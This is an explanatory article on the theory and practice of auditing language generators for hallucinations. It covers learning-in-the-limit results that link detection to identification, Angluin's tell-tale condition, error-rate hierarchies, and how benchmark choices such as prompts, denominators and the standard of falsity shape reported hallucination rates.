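# Auditing whether a language generator is hallucinating: what can be tested from its outputs, and the limits of such audits

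## The auditing problem and its basic terms

A language generator is a program that produces text, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. A fluent, convincing falsehood from such a system is usually called a "hallucination", and a hallucination audit is an attempt to find out, from outside, whether a particular generator produces them. The auditor may be a person or another program. In practical research on these audits, people collect a model's answers and score them. Mathematical research concerns whether any procedure could lead the auditor to a correct verdict, and it defines its terms more precisely.

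Brunello (2026) points out in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* that the literature has no single definition of "hallucination". The word can mean text that is factually wrong, departs from the input, or is logically inconsistent. The theory avoids this dispute by assuming a set of valid outputs and counting everything outside it as a hallucination. Truth is the natural standard for validity, but faithfulness to a source document would work as well, because the standard affects the mathematics only through the choice of the set.

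### Two sets and one question

The domain is the set of all strings that could come up. A string is any finite sequence of characters, such as a sentence or a line of code. The domain is infinite but countable, meaning its strings can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without missing any.

The auditing problem involves two subsets of the domain. The target set, K, contains the valid strings, for instance all true statements. The output set, G, contains every string that the generator can produce. The generator hallucinates if at least one member of G is outside K. The auditor therefore needs to determine whether G is a subset of K (G ⊆ K), which is called the containment test.

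This formulation comes from *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025), which illustrates it with numbers in place of sentences. In the example, the domain is the positive whole numbers and K is the even ones. A generator that outputs the multiples of 4 passes the test because they are all even, while one that outputs the multiples of 3 fails because some of them, such as 3, 9 and 15, are odd.

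A generator fails the test if it produces any invalid output, but it doesn't have to produce every valid one to pass. Every second multiple of 3 is even, so the failing generator has infinitely many valid outputs, but a single odd number would have been enough to fail it. The passing generator never produces 2, 6 or 10, and a program that printed only "4" forever would also pass.

### What the auditor knows and may ask

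In the model, the auditor has a list of candidates for K, written L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, and knows that K is on it. The auditor does not have a complete description of K, because nobody has a complete description of the truth. The candidates are called "languages" because the field grew out of the study of grammar, but any set of strings qualifies. In the numerical example, Lᵢ could be the multiples of i, so that L₁ is all the numbers and L₂ the even ones. Karbasi and colleagues suggest reading each candidate as a possible "world" that fixes which statements are accurate. The auditor knows all the possible worlds but not which one is actual. The output set G can be any subset of the domain, whether or not it is on the list.

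The list may be infinite but must be countable. This is a mild requirement, because every grammar or computer program is a finite text, and there are only countably many finite texts, so grammars and programs can define only countably many sets.

The auditor's evidence about K is an enumeration, an endless stream that shows one member of K at each step. An imaginary adversary chooses the order and may repeat strings, but every member of K must appear at some finite step. The adversary can therefore delay a member such as the number 2 for a billion steps, but not forever. The stream contains only positive examples, so the auditor never sees a string labeled "false".

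At each step the auditor may also ask finitely many membership queries, and it receives correct answers. It may ask whether a string x is in a given candidate Lᵢ or whether x is in G, but not whether x is in K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) explain the same restriction for a closely related model in *Language Generation in the Limit*. A learner can ask whether x is in L₇, and L₇ may in fact be K, but the learner does not know which candidate is K.

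At each step, the auditor makes its queries and then gives a verdict, "hallucinates" or "does not hallucinate". It gets no feedback on whether the verdict was right. It succeeds in the limit if all its verdicts are correct after some finite number of steps. An auditor succeeds for a collection only if this holds for every K in the collection, every order of presentation and every G.

A short strategy meets this standard for the multiples. The auditor guesses that K consists of the multiples of the smallest number seen so far. At step t, the auditor tests the numbers from 1 to t and declares a hallucination if any of them is in G but not in the guessed K. Suppose K is the even numbers and the adversary opens with 8, 16, 24, 32, 2.

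| Step | New example | Guess at K | Numbers tested | Verdict if G is the multiples of 4 | Verdict if G is the multiples of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | multiples of 8 | 1 | does not hallucinate | does not hallucinate (wrong) |
| 2 | 16 | multiples of 8 | 1 to 2 | does not hallucinate | does not hallucinate (wrong) |
| 3 | 24 | multiples of 8 | 1 to 3 | does not hallucinate | hallucinates |
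| 4 | 32 | multiples of 8 | 1 to 4 | hallucinates (wrong) | hallucinates |
| 5 | 2 | multiples of 2 | 1 to 5 | does not hallucinate | hallucinates |

Both columns stay correct from step 5 onward, but the auditor cannot know this because a 1 might still arrive. K would then be all the numbers, and the multiples of 3 would not be hallucinations. Success in the limit guarantees that the mistakes eventually end, but not that the auditor can tell when they have.

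Judging a single output is far easier in this setting than auditing a whole generator. To decide in the limit whether a string x is valid, an auditor can answer "invalid" until x appears in the stream and "valid" from then on. If x is in K, it appears at some finite step, and if it isn't, "invalid" was correct from the start. This method works for every collection, but it doesn't help anyone who needs an answer by a fixed time, because there is no limit on how long a valid string may take to appear. The containment test is hard because the output set G can be infinite, and then there is no finite step by which all of its members have appeared.

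The two problems are still related. One output that a reliable judge has found invalid is enough to prove that the generator fails the containment test, but no finite number of valid outputs can prove that it passes.

### From Gold's game to the detection game

The rules date from 1967, when the theorist E. Mark Gold described a guessing game in which a learner reads a stream of information about an unknown language and, at each step, guesses which candidate is the language. The learner wins if, after some finite time, its guesses are all the same and all correct. This is called identification in the limit. Part of the background was how children learn to speak. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) recalls the observation that a child seems to work from largely correct sentences and somehow arrives at a grammar.

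Gold compared two kinds of stream: a "text", which shows only members of the language, and an "informant", which presents every string and labels it as a member or not. According to his abstract, as reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, a learner given an informant can identify every context-sensitive language, a large and expressive class. A learner given only a text cannot identify even every regular language, meaning every set of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition under which a collection of languages is identifiable from text, and few of the collections that people care about meet it.

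Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's text and his adversary but changed the learner's task. Instead of naming K, the learner must output at each step a string that has not yet appeared in the stream. It wins if all its outputs from some finite step onward belong to K. One of their examples shows how much this relaxes the problem. The candidates are all the evenly spaced sequences of integers that either start at some integer and increase forever or extend forever in both directions.

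Identification fails here because an adversary can keep any learner changing its guess. The adversary shows 0, then −1, then 1, 2, 3 and so on, as if K were all the integers from −1 up. A successful learner must eventually guess exactly this set, because the stream might continue that way forever. Once the learner does, the adversary shows −2 and resumes counting upward until the learner guesses all the integers from −2 up, and then shows −3. If this continues forever, the stream includes every integer, so K is the set of all integers and the learner has guessed wrongly infinitely often.

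Generation on the same collection takes two examples. Suppose the learner has seen 5 and 9. Every candidate that contains both also contains 13, 17, 21 and so on, so the learner can output those numbers forever without finding out which candidate is K.

Most collections offer no such shortcut, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation is still possible for every countable collection of infinite languages. Using only queries of the form "is this string in Lᵢ?", a single algorithm eventually produces only new, valid strings, whichever candidate is K and whatever the order of the examples. The languages have to be infinite because the learner would otherwise run out of new strings. The algorithm may sacrifice breadth, since its outputs can come from an ever sparser part of K. The theorem does not extend to every uncountable collection. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*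 (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) constructs one on which an adversary can keep any given algorithm from ever producing a correct string.

The theorem shows that a generator that eventually stops erring can exist, but not whether a given generator is one. Karbasi and colleagues studied that question as a third game, in which the adversary picks an output set G along with K and the learner must judge whether G contains errors. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) describes this as the problem of auditing a generator. Karbasi and colleagues proved that detecting such errors is possible for exactly the collections that allow identification, so it is rarely possible from positive examples, whereas generation always is.

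### What the model leaves out

Karbasi and colleagues deliberately assume an auditor with endless time, unlimited computing power and a perfect memory, which no real auditor has. If even this auditor must fail on some collection, the problem itself is the cause, and faster hardware or a better algorithm cannot fix it.

Positive results are also weaker than they sound, because success in the limit sets no bound on when the last mistake occurs. Kleinberg and colleagues give a two-language example for the generation game. Suppose the two candidates share exactly n strings, and the adversary shows those first. At the next step the learner has to output a string that belongs to only one of the candidates, and the adversary declares the other to be K. The last mistake can therefore come at step n + 1, and n can be arbitrarily large. The wait can also be long for families of languages that were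 not designed to be difficult. *Language Generation* (2025) proves that, for finite families of regular languages, the number of examples needed can grow as a double exponential in the size of the family, and that for context-free languages, the next class up, no computable bound exists. Both results concern generation, which is the easier task in the limit.

Two other assumptions help the auditor. It has a list of candidate languages that is certain to include the true one, and it can check whether G contains any given string. An auditor of a deployed model can usually only sample outputs and inspect them. These assumptions also make a negative result stronger and a positive result weaker. The adversarial order of the examples, however, makes the auditor's task harder, so it might seem to be the reason for an impossibility result. Karbasi and colleagues state that their results also hold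 when examples are drawn at random.

The stream is also free of errors, unlike any large body of text from the internet. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a single error makes identification impossible. Suppose each candidate is all the positive whole numbers except one. From a clean stream, a learner can find the missing number in the limit by always guessing the smallest number that has not yet appeared. But if the stream may contain one false example, then 1, 2, 3, … is a valid presentation of every candidate, since the false example may be the missing number itself, and no learner can tell the candidates apart. An auditor has the same problem. If G is everything except 5, the generator is clean when 5 is the missing number and hallucinates when 7 is, but the stream is the same in both cases. Errors affect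 generation much less. Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, found that for the regular languages and two other classes, finitely many false examples add only a linear term to the number of examples a generator needs.

The detection game also leaves out prompts. Its generator emits strings, whereas a chatbot answers questions, and whether "Paris" is valid depends on what the user asked. Kleinberg and Mullainathan handle this for generation by treating the prompt and its continuation as one string, which must belong to K. They prove a version of their theorem for prompts that have arbitrarily long continuations in every candidate language. Butoi and Cotterell found that prompting changes their bounds on the number of examples by at most a constant factor in the exponent. Karbasi and colleagues expect their results to extend to prompts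 but have not proved it.

The last simplification is that every statement is either in K or not, though many statements are vague, disputed, or true only on a charitable reading. Karbasi and colleagues concede this and argue that a negative result for the simplified case strongly indicates that the realistic case is even harder. That is reasonable as long as the auditor must still rule on the clear cases. But the containment test has no right answer for a statement with no settled truth value, so someone has to decide how to count such statements before the audit starts.

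## Deciding what the audit should establish

Before an auditor collects any outputs, someone has to decide which claim the audit will test. The containment test is the strictest option, since it requires that no output is ever false. A weaker claim is that the rate of false outputs is below some threshold, such as 1 in 100. An auditor may also want to know whether one particular output, such as a drug dose that a chatbot has just recommended, is false.

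| Claim | In symbols | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| No output is ever false | G ⊆ K | One false output refutes it, but no finite number of true outputs proves it |
| False outputs are rarer than a threshold β | P(x ∉ K) < β, for x drawn from the generator | A random sample of judged outputs, up to a stated chance of error |
| This output is false | x ∉ K | A reliable judgment of x |

What an audit should establish depends on who will use it. A hospital choosing between two models wants to know how often each one errs. A doctor reading one answer needs to know whether that answer is false, and an error rate of 4% is little help because it doesn't show which answers are false. Both tasks involve judging single outputs, since an auditor estimates an error rate by judging outputs one at a time and counting the false ones.

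### Why almost every deployed model fails the containment test

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score z for each of the n tokens in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token gets a probability above zero. Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Australia is" and gives "Canberra" a score of 15 and "Sydney" a score of 5. If we ignore all other tokens, "Sydney" has a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The probability of a whole string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it can be very small but never zero. The output set G therefore contains every string up to the model's maximum length, including false ones.

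The auditor can therefore give the verdict without examining the model. A model with random weights and a model that would produce a falsehood once in the lifetime of the universe both fail the containment test, so the test can't help anyone choose between them.

Developers can change this at the decoding stage, where software picks the next token from the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.95. Each of these methods gives most strings a probability of exactly zero, so containment becomes a real question again. (Rounding inside the computer can also turn minute probabilities into zeros.)

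But these methods remove improbable tokens, and a false token may well be probable. If a model has learned a fact wrongly and gives "Sydney" a probability of 60%, greedy decoding will produce "Sydney" every time. The auditor would still have to check the answer to every possible prompt.

A weakened form of containment is testable. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. A claim like this covers a finite list of questions and a finite number of attempts, and it becomes much harder to meet as the number of attempts grows. If a model errs on a question 1% of the time, independently on each attempt, it has a 90% chance of getting 10 attempts right, a 37% chance of getting 100 right and a 0.004% chance of getting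 1,000 right. As the attempts increase, the claim approaches containment, which fails at any error rate above zero.

### Generators that err forever at a bounded rate

If a generator will never stop making mistakes, the useful question is how frequent they are. Panigrahi and colleagues put this question into the generation game. Let Wₜ be the number of steps up to step t at which the algorithm failed to output a valid string that the adversary had not yet shown. The algorithm generates at rate β if

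lim sup |Wₜ| / t ≤ β as t → ∞

For any positive margin, however small, the share of wrong steps eventually stays below β plus that margin. An error rate of 5% allows infinitely many errors. It also allows any finite run of errors at the start, because their share of all steps shrinks toward zero as more steps follow.

An error rate that goes to zero is still a weaker guarantee than a finite number of errors. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) gives the example of a generator that errs only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. It makes 19 errors in the first million steps and 29 in the first billion, so its error rate goes to zero although it never stops making errors.

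Panigrahi and colleagues proved that for some collections the generator must keep making errors forever, even though their share of its outputs can shrink toward zero. Their example is a tree in which every node has two children and a node at depth d holds d strings of its own. Each candidate language consists of all the strings along one endless path down from the root. Once the adversary shows a string from some node, the node's other strings must also be valid, so the generator can output those. It has to guess only when the adversary has shown all the strings at a node. It must then guess which child comes next, and the adversary can always choose the other one. After 100 levels the adversary has shown 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 strings and forced 100 errors, an error rate of about 2%. After 1,000 levels the rate is about 0.2%.

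A modified tree forces a higher rate. Suppose each node has five children and holds three safe strings and eight doubtful ones. Every candidate whose path passes through the node contains all three safe strings and exactly one of the doubtful strings. The adversary shows the safe strings first, and the generator gets two steps right by naming safe strings that the adversary has not shown yet. Then it has to guess twice, and both guesses fail because the adversary always has a doubtful string and a child node left that the generator has not touched. Two outputs in every four are wrong, and no algorithm can do better. By varying these numbers, Panigrahi and colleagues proved that for every β above 0 and up to 1, some collection can be generated at rate β but not at any lower rate. The hierarchy is therefore strict, since each increase in the permitted rate makes it possible to generate new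 collections.

In the most extreme case, an algorithm may never produce a correct string, so no rate below 1 is achievable. The collection in this case consists of all infinite sets of positive whole numbers. The adversary first shows 1 and then always shows a number larger than any that either player has named. It therefore never shows a number that the generator has already output, and K is the set of numbers that the adversary shows.

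All these collections must be uncountable, because a generator can eventually stop erring on any countable one. On countable collections, permission to err instead lets the generator cover more of K. Strauss and colleagues studied an adversary that permanently withholds part of K. Even when the adversary reveals almost none of K, their algorithm covers nearly all of it, and the share of its outputs that are errors tends to zero. The best coverage guarantee for generators that eventually stop erring falls to almost nothing in that case.

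Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, found a similar effect when they ranked the strings by plausibility and gave each one a deadline. They constructed a family of languages on which, for every generator that eventually stops erring, the share of K produced on time keeps falling back toward zero, however generous the deadlines. The early examples fit a small, sparse language as well as a large one, so a generator that has to stop erring must stay inside the small one. If the generator may err at a vanishing rate, and the deadlines grow faster than linearly with a string's rank, it can produce half of K on time. No generator can guarantee more than half, because the adversary can present the other strings first. An auditor who insists on zero errors may therefore be selecting for generators that fail to produce most of K.

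These theorems concern what generators can achieve and do not show that an auditor could measure the hallucination rate. In this game, no finite record can determine the rate, because a generator can be right for a million steps and wrong at every later step. Karbasi and colleagues left open whether an auditor could detect, in the limit, that the density of hallucinations exceeds a threshold.

A deployed model with fixed weights is easier to audit than an adversary's generator because the auditor can repeatedly draw outputs from the same distribution. The share of false outputs in a random sample estimates the error rate, and larger samples give more precise estimates. For some kinds of fact, theory also gives a minimum error rate for any model whose probabilities are well calibrated. But the auditor has to specify the distribution. Strauss and colleagues point out that an infinite set of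 strings has no uniform distribution, so an error rate over all strings is undefined until someone chooses how to weight them.

### Choosing the prompts

With a chatbot, most of this choice concerns the prompts. The rate is an average over them:

rate = Σ q(u) · P(false answer | u), summed over all prompts u

Here q(u) is the share of prompt u in the use that the audit is meant to represent. Suppose a model gives false answers to 2% of everyday questions and to 40% of requests for legal citations. If citation requests make up 5% of the prompts, the overall rate of false answers is 3.9%. At a law firm where they make up half, the rate is 21%.

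Public tests often use unusually hard prompts. AA-Omniscience, a test run by the firm Artificial Analysis, is one of the best-known sources of hallucination figures. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They wanted questions only an expert could answer, and they tried each one on models from many laboratories to keep the set difficult. The current version has 3,000 questions, all private, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and each model answers the set once, without search or other tools. The results therefore describe how a model handles specialized facts from memory, and are a poor guide to how often it misleads someone who asks easier questions or lets it look things up.

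The instructions given with a question matter too. Jackson and colleagues tell each model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A chatbot without that instruction may guess more often.

The wording of a question can change the result. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) tested language models on up to 30 paraphrases of each question and also varied the instructions and decoding settings. Some wrong answers became right under at least one variation, and they call these errors "semantic illusions". They reserve "confabulation" for confident errors that persisted under every variation. Their labels became fairly stable after about ten paraphrases. An auditor who asks each question in only one way will count both kinds of error alike. Using several paraphrases avoids this, but the auditor then has to decide in advance whether a model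 fails a question when it gets one wording wrong or only when it gets all of them wrong.

### Choosing the denominator

Suppose that a model faces 1,000 questions, answers 400 correctly, answers 354 wrongly and declines the other 246. Its "hallucination rate" could be any of the following:

| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 354 / 1,000 | 35.4% |
| Answers given | 354 / 754 | 47% |
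| Questions not answered correctly | 354 / 600 | 59% |

The share of all questions answered wrongly indicates how often a user will receive a falsehood, and the share of given answers that are wrong indicates how far to trust an answer from the model. The 59% measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't get right.

AA-Omniscience uses this last denominator. Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as

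i / (p + i + a)

where i is the number of incorrect answers, p the number of partially correct ones and a the number of questions that the model declined. A partially correct answer is accurate but lacks detail, such as "25" when the reference answer is 24.8.

The invented model above has the same rate as a real one. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In early November, the lowest rates on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+.

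The 59% is a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, though it is easy to misread as the share of answers that are false. Multiplying it by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the share of all questions that received false answers. A model with a 59% rate that gets two thirds of the questions right therefore gives false answers to about 20% of all questions. One newsletter article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, described the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, yet reported a model with 54% accuracy and a rate of 88%. By that definition, the correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142%. With the firm's denominator, the model gave false answers to about 40% of the questions.

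The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. On the version 1.1 page, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of all questions wrongly. That is roughly 69% of the questions it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and fewer than 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers, but also over four times as many false ones. Which model is preferable depends on how harmful a false answer is compared with no answer.

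A model can have a low hallucination rate while answering few questions correctly. On the older question set, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page was 1%, for a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. It must have declined or only partly answered nearly all the questions that it did not get right. Just as the program that prints only "4" passes the containment test, a program that always printed "I don't know" would have a hallucination rate of 0%. Its net score would be 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025.

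Rates can be compared over time only if they use the same questions as well as the same denominator. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% on the older question set for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the set by removing public questions and ones that had become too easy, adding new ones, and revising others that were ambiguous or wrong. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the new set, so it is not evidence that this model guesses more than GPT-6 Astra did.

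The measured rate of hallucination also depends on whether repeated outputs count each time. Suppose K is the set of even numbers and a generator prints "4" at 99 steps out of every 100 and a new odd number at the other. Only 1% of its outputs are false, but after 100,000 steps it has produced 1,001 different strings, of which 1,000 are false. Panigrahi and colleagues analyzed both ways of counting and proved a strict hierarchy for each. An audit of what users see should usually count every repetition, because each one reaches a reader. Counting distinct strings makes more sense if someone plans to collect a model's outputs into a database and remove the duplicates.

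### Choosing what counts as false

Someone also has to choose the standard that defines K, usually either truth about the world or faithfulness to a document supplied with the prompt. Kim and colleagues recount that early research on text generation mostly used faithfulness to a document. Truth about the world became a more common standard as large language models spread.

A summary can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article that says the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1899, when it was actually completed in 1889. A summary that repeats the article's date is faithful but false. If the summary silently corrects the date, or adds a true fact that the article doesn't mention, it is unfaithful even though it is true. The document standard is usually easier to apply because the auditor has all the reference material, but it can't reveal errors in the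 documents themselves.

Artificial Analysis uses both standards in different tests. AA-Omniscience compares answers with facts from authoritative sources. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a test of legal work, checks each piece of work against the documents supplied for the task and gives no credit to any piece with a material hallucination. A model's result on one test is weak evidence of how it would do on the other, because recalling an obscure fact and reading a contract accurately are different skills.

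Researchers also disagree about whether an error has to be confident to count as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues think it does, because an answer that admits doubt warns the reader to check it. They examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 reported doing so in their own work.

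This affects the count whenever a model hedges. The AA-Omniscience grader is a language model, and its instructions include an example in which a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, then suggests two names, one of them wrong. The grader should treat this as a declined question. In another example, the correct answer is version 1.5.0 of a software library and the model answers "1.5". The grader should mark this as incorrect, although the instructions describe the answer as "correct but incomplete". It therefore counts toward the hallucination rate, just as an outright fabrication does.

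## Auditing with true examples only

An auditor who has chosen a claim needs reference material to compare the outputs with. True statements are the easiest to collect, because encyclopedias, law reports and textbooks record them, while few publications list false statements. In the mathematical model, an auditor with only true statements sees a stream of members of K and has to decide whether G ⊆ K.

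Karbasi and colleagues proved that, for a countable collection of candidate languages, some auditor given only true examples succeeds in the limit if and only if some learner can identify every language in the collection in the limit.

The two tasks are equally hard, which is surprising because the learner has to pick K out of a list that may be infinite, while the auditor only answers a yes-or-no question. The proof turns any successful learner into an auditor and any successful auditor into a learner.

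### Turning a learner into an auditor

Suppose a learner can identify every K in the collection, and number the strings of the domain x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. At step t, the auditor does the following:

1. It gives the learner the t examples seen so far and notes which candidate the learner guesses.
2. It asks which of the strings x₁ to xₜ are in G, and which are in the guessed candidate.
3. It says "hallucinates" if any of these strings is in G but not in the guessed candidate. Otherwise it says "does not hallucinate".

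The rules allow all these queries, because the auditor asks about a numbered candidate and never directly about K.

From some step t* onward, the learner's guess is K. If G ⊆ K, the auditor finds no string in G that is outside K, so every verdict from t* onward is correct. If G contains a false string, that string has some position i* in the numbering, and the auditor tests it at every step from i* onward. Every verdict is then correct from the later of t* and i* onward.

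The first section's strategy for multiples works this way. Its learner guesses the multiples of the smallest number it has seen. If K is the even numbers and G is the multiples of 3, the first false output is 3, so i* = 3. The number 2 arrives at step 5, so t* = 5. The proof therefore guarantees correct verdicts from step 5.

### Turning an auditor into a learner

The converse is harder to see because each verdict is only a yes or a no, but the learner can run the auditor as often as it likes on output sets it chooses. It can treat each candidate Lᵢ as the output set of an imaginary generator. When the auditor queries whether x is in G, the learner checks whether x is in Lᵢ and returns the answer.

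At step t, the learner goes through the candidates L₁ to Lₜ:

1. It discards every candidate that lacks one of the examples seen so far.
2. For each remaining candidate, it runs a separate copy of the auditor, with the candidate as the output set and the same examples as evidence about K.
3. It guesses the first candidate on the list for which the auditor says "does not hallucinate". If there is none, it guesses L₁.

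In the long run, only K passes both checks:

| How the candidate relates to K | Do the examples eventually rule it out? | Auditor's eventual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It equals K | No | does not hallucinate |
| It lacks part of K and contains nothing false | Yes | does not hallucinate |
| It lacks part of K and contains something false | Yes | hallucinates |
| It contains all of K and something false | No | hallucinates |

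If a candidate lacks some string of K, the adversary must eventually show that string, and the learner then discards the candidate. Examples can't rule out a candidate that contains all of K plus other strings, because every example also belongs to that candidate. The auditor rules it out, since a generator with that output set would hallucinate. The auditor wouldn't be enough without the examples, because it would accept a candidate that is a proper subset of K.

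All the wrong candidates ahead of K must also drop out by some finite step. Suppose K first appears on the list at position z. Only z − 1 candidates come before it, and each of them permanently fails one of the checks after some finite step. K also permanently passes both checks after some finite step. After the last of these steps, the learner always guesses K, because it takes the first candidate that passes, even if wrong candidates further down the list also pass.

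For example, let K be the multiples of 4, which is L₄ on the list of multiples. L₃ is ruled out as soon as a number that isn't a multiple of 3 appears in the stream. L₁ and L₂ contain every multiple of 4, so they fit all the examples, but the auditor eventually outputs "hallucinates" for both because they also contain 2, which is not in K. If the adversary starts with 8, 16 and 24, L₈ also fits for a while, but it comes after L₄ on the list.

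In this argument, the learner runs the auditor only on sets from the list, so the task would be no easier if the auditor knew that G was one of the candidates, or even which one.

### Tell-tale sets

The theorem lets auditors use Dana Angluin's 1980 condition for identifiability, which concerns candidates that are too large. If a learner guesses a set that contains all of K and more, no example will ever contradict the guess, because the stream contains only members of K. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) call this problem over-generalization in *On the Limits of Language Generation*.

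Angluin's condition is that every candidate Lᵢ has a "tell-tale", a finite set Tᵢ of its own strings such that

Tᵢ ⊆ Lⱼ ⊊ Lᵢ holds for no candidate Lⱼ

In words, no smaller candidate inside Lᵢ contains the whole tell-tale Tᵢ. Once all of Tᵢ has appeared in the stream, K can't be one of those smaller candidates, so the learner can guess Lᵢ without over-generalizing. K could still differ from Lᵢ by containing strings outside it, in which case one of those strings eventually appears.

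A learner can therefore guess the first candidate that contains all the examples seen so far and whose whole tell-tale is among them. The learner never settles on a candidate larger than K, because that candidate's tell-tale includes at least one string outside K, which never appears. The tell-tale thus serves the same purpose as the auditor in the proof above.

The learner must also be able to find the tell-tales. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) emphasizes that their existence is not enough. Conversely, any learner that identifies the collection can be used to build a procedure that lists the tell-tales.

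Every finite collection satisfies the condition. We can build a tell-tale for Lᵢ by picking, for each smaller candidate inside Lᵢ, one string of Lᵢ that the candidate lacks. With finitely many candidates, this gives a finite set. The same construction works for an infinite collection if each string belongs to only finitely many candidates. We first pick any string of Lᵢ, which rules out every candidate that lacks it and leaves only finitely many to handle as before. Angluin's "pattern languages" are an example. Each consists of all the strings that fit a template of fixed letters and blanks, and a string fits only finitely many templates because a template can't be longer than the string.

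The regular languages fail the condition because they include the set of all strings and every finite set of strings. No finite set T can be a tell-tale for the set of all strings, since T is itself a smaller candidate that contains every string in T. Kalavasis and colleagues cite Gold's more general result that a collection cannot be identified from true examples if it includes every finite language and at least one infinite one.

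### A collection that auditors can handle

In the collection of multiples, Lᵢ has the one-element tell-tale {i}. If Lⱼ contains i, then i is a multiple of j, and so is every multiple of i. Lⱼ therefore contains all of Lᵢ and can't be a smaller set inside it. For example, the candidates that contain 6 are L₁, L₂, L₃ and L₆, and each contains every multiple of 6.

The rule "guess the multiples of the smallest number seen" identifies K because the smallest multiple of k is k itself, which must appear at some step. A learner can often identify K sooner by guessing the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen. After seeing 8 and 12, it would guess the multiples of 4, even if 4 hasn't appeared. Either learner gives a successful auditor.

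Karbasi and colleagues use this collection as their first example and state in their preprint that no auditor exists for it. This is wrong and contradicts their own theorem. They later point out, correctly, that L₁, the set of all positive whole numbers, fits every possible stream, so a learner can't rule it out by checking the examples for consistency. A learner that relies only on consistency therefore fails, but one that uses the smallest number seen can succeed. The theorem still holds because neither half of its proof depends on this example.

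### A collection that defeats every auditor

For a collection on which auditing really is impossible, let the candidates be

- N, the set of all positive whole numbers, and
- for each n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the set Aₙ, which contains all the even numbers and the first n odd numbers.

A₀ is therefore the even numbers, and A₂ is the even numbers together with 1 and 3. Let G be N, so the generator can output every number. It does not hallucinate if K is N, but it does if K is any Aₙ.

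The adversary begins to list the even numbers. Each time the auditor says "hallucinates", the adversary releases the next odd number. It lists the released odd numbers among the even ones, so that every even number and every released odd number eventually appears.

Suppose the auditor answers "hallucinates" only n times, for some finite n. The adversary then releases only n odd numbers, so the stream shows exactly the members of Aₙ, and K is Aₙ. The generator hallucinates because it can output the odd numbers that the adversary never released. After its last "hallucinates", the auditor answers "does not hallucinate" at every step, and each of these answers is wrong.

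Now suppose the auditor says "hallucinates" infinitely many times. The adversary releases every odd number, so the stream contains every positive whole number and K is N. The generator therefore does not hallucinate, and the auditor fails in this case too because it is wrong infinitely often.

| Auditor's rule | K | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Always say "hallucinates" | N | Every verdict |
| Always say "does not hallucinate" | A₀ | Every verdict |
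| Say "hallucinates" for the first 10 steps only | A₁₀ | Every verdict from step 11 onward |
| Say "hallucinates" whenever the last 1,000 examples were all even | N | Every "hallucinates", of which there are infinitely many |

The adversary does not cheat by choosing K during the game. The auditor follows an algorithm, so the adversary can predict its verdicts on any stream. The whole stream, and with it K, is therefore fixed before the game starts.

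Angluin's condition leads to the same conclusion. Any finite set of numbers contains only finitely many odd ones, so it fits inside some Aₙ, which is a proper subset of N. N therefore has no tell-tale. It is the only candidate without one, since the nth odd number is a tell-tale for Aₙ when n is at least 1, and the number 2 is one for A₀. Without N, a learner can identify K by guessing the even numbers plus all odd numbers up to the largest one seen, so including N is enough to make the collection impossible to audit.

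The auditor in this example already knows that G can output every number, so seeing more outputs, or even G's full code, would not help. It lacks information about K, because it cannot tell whether the odd numbers in the stream will ever stop. A single odd number labeled "false" would settle the matter.

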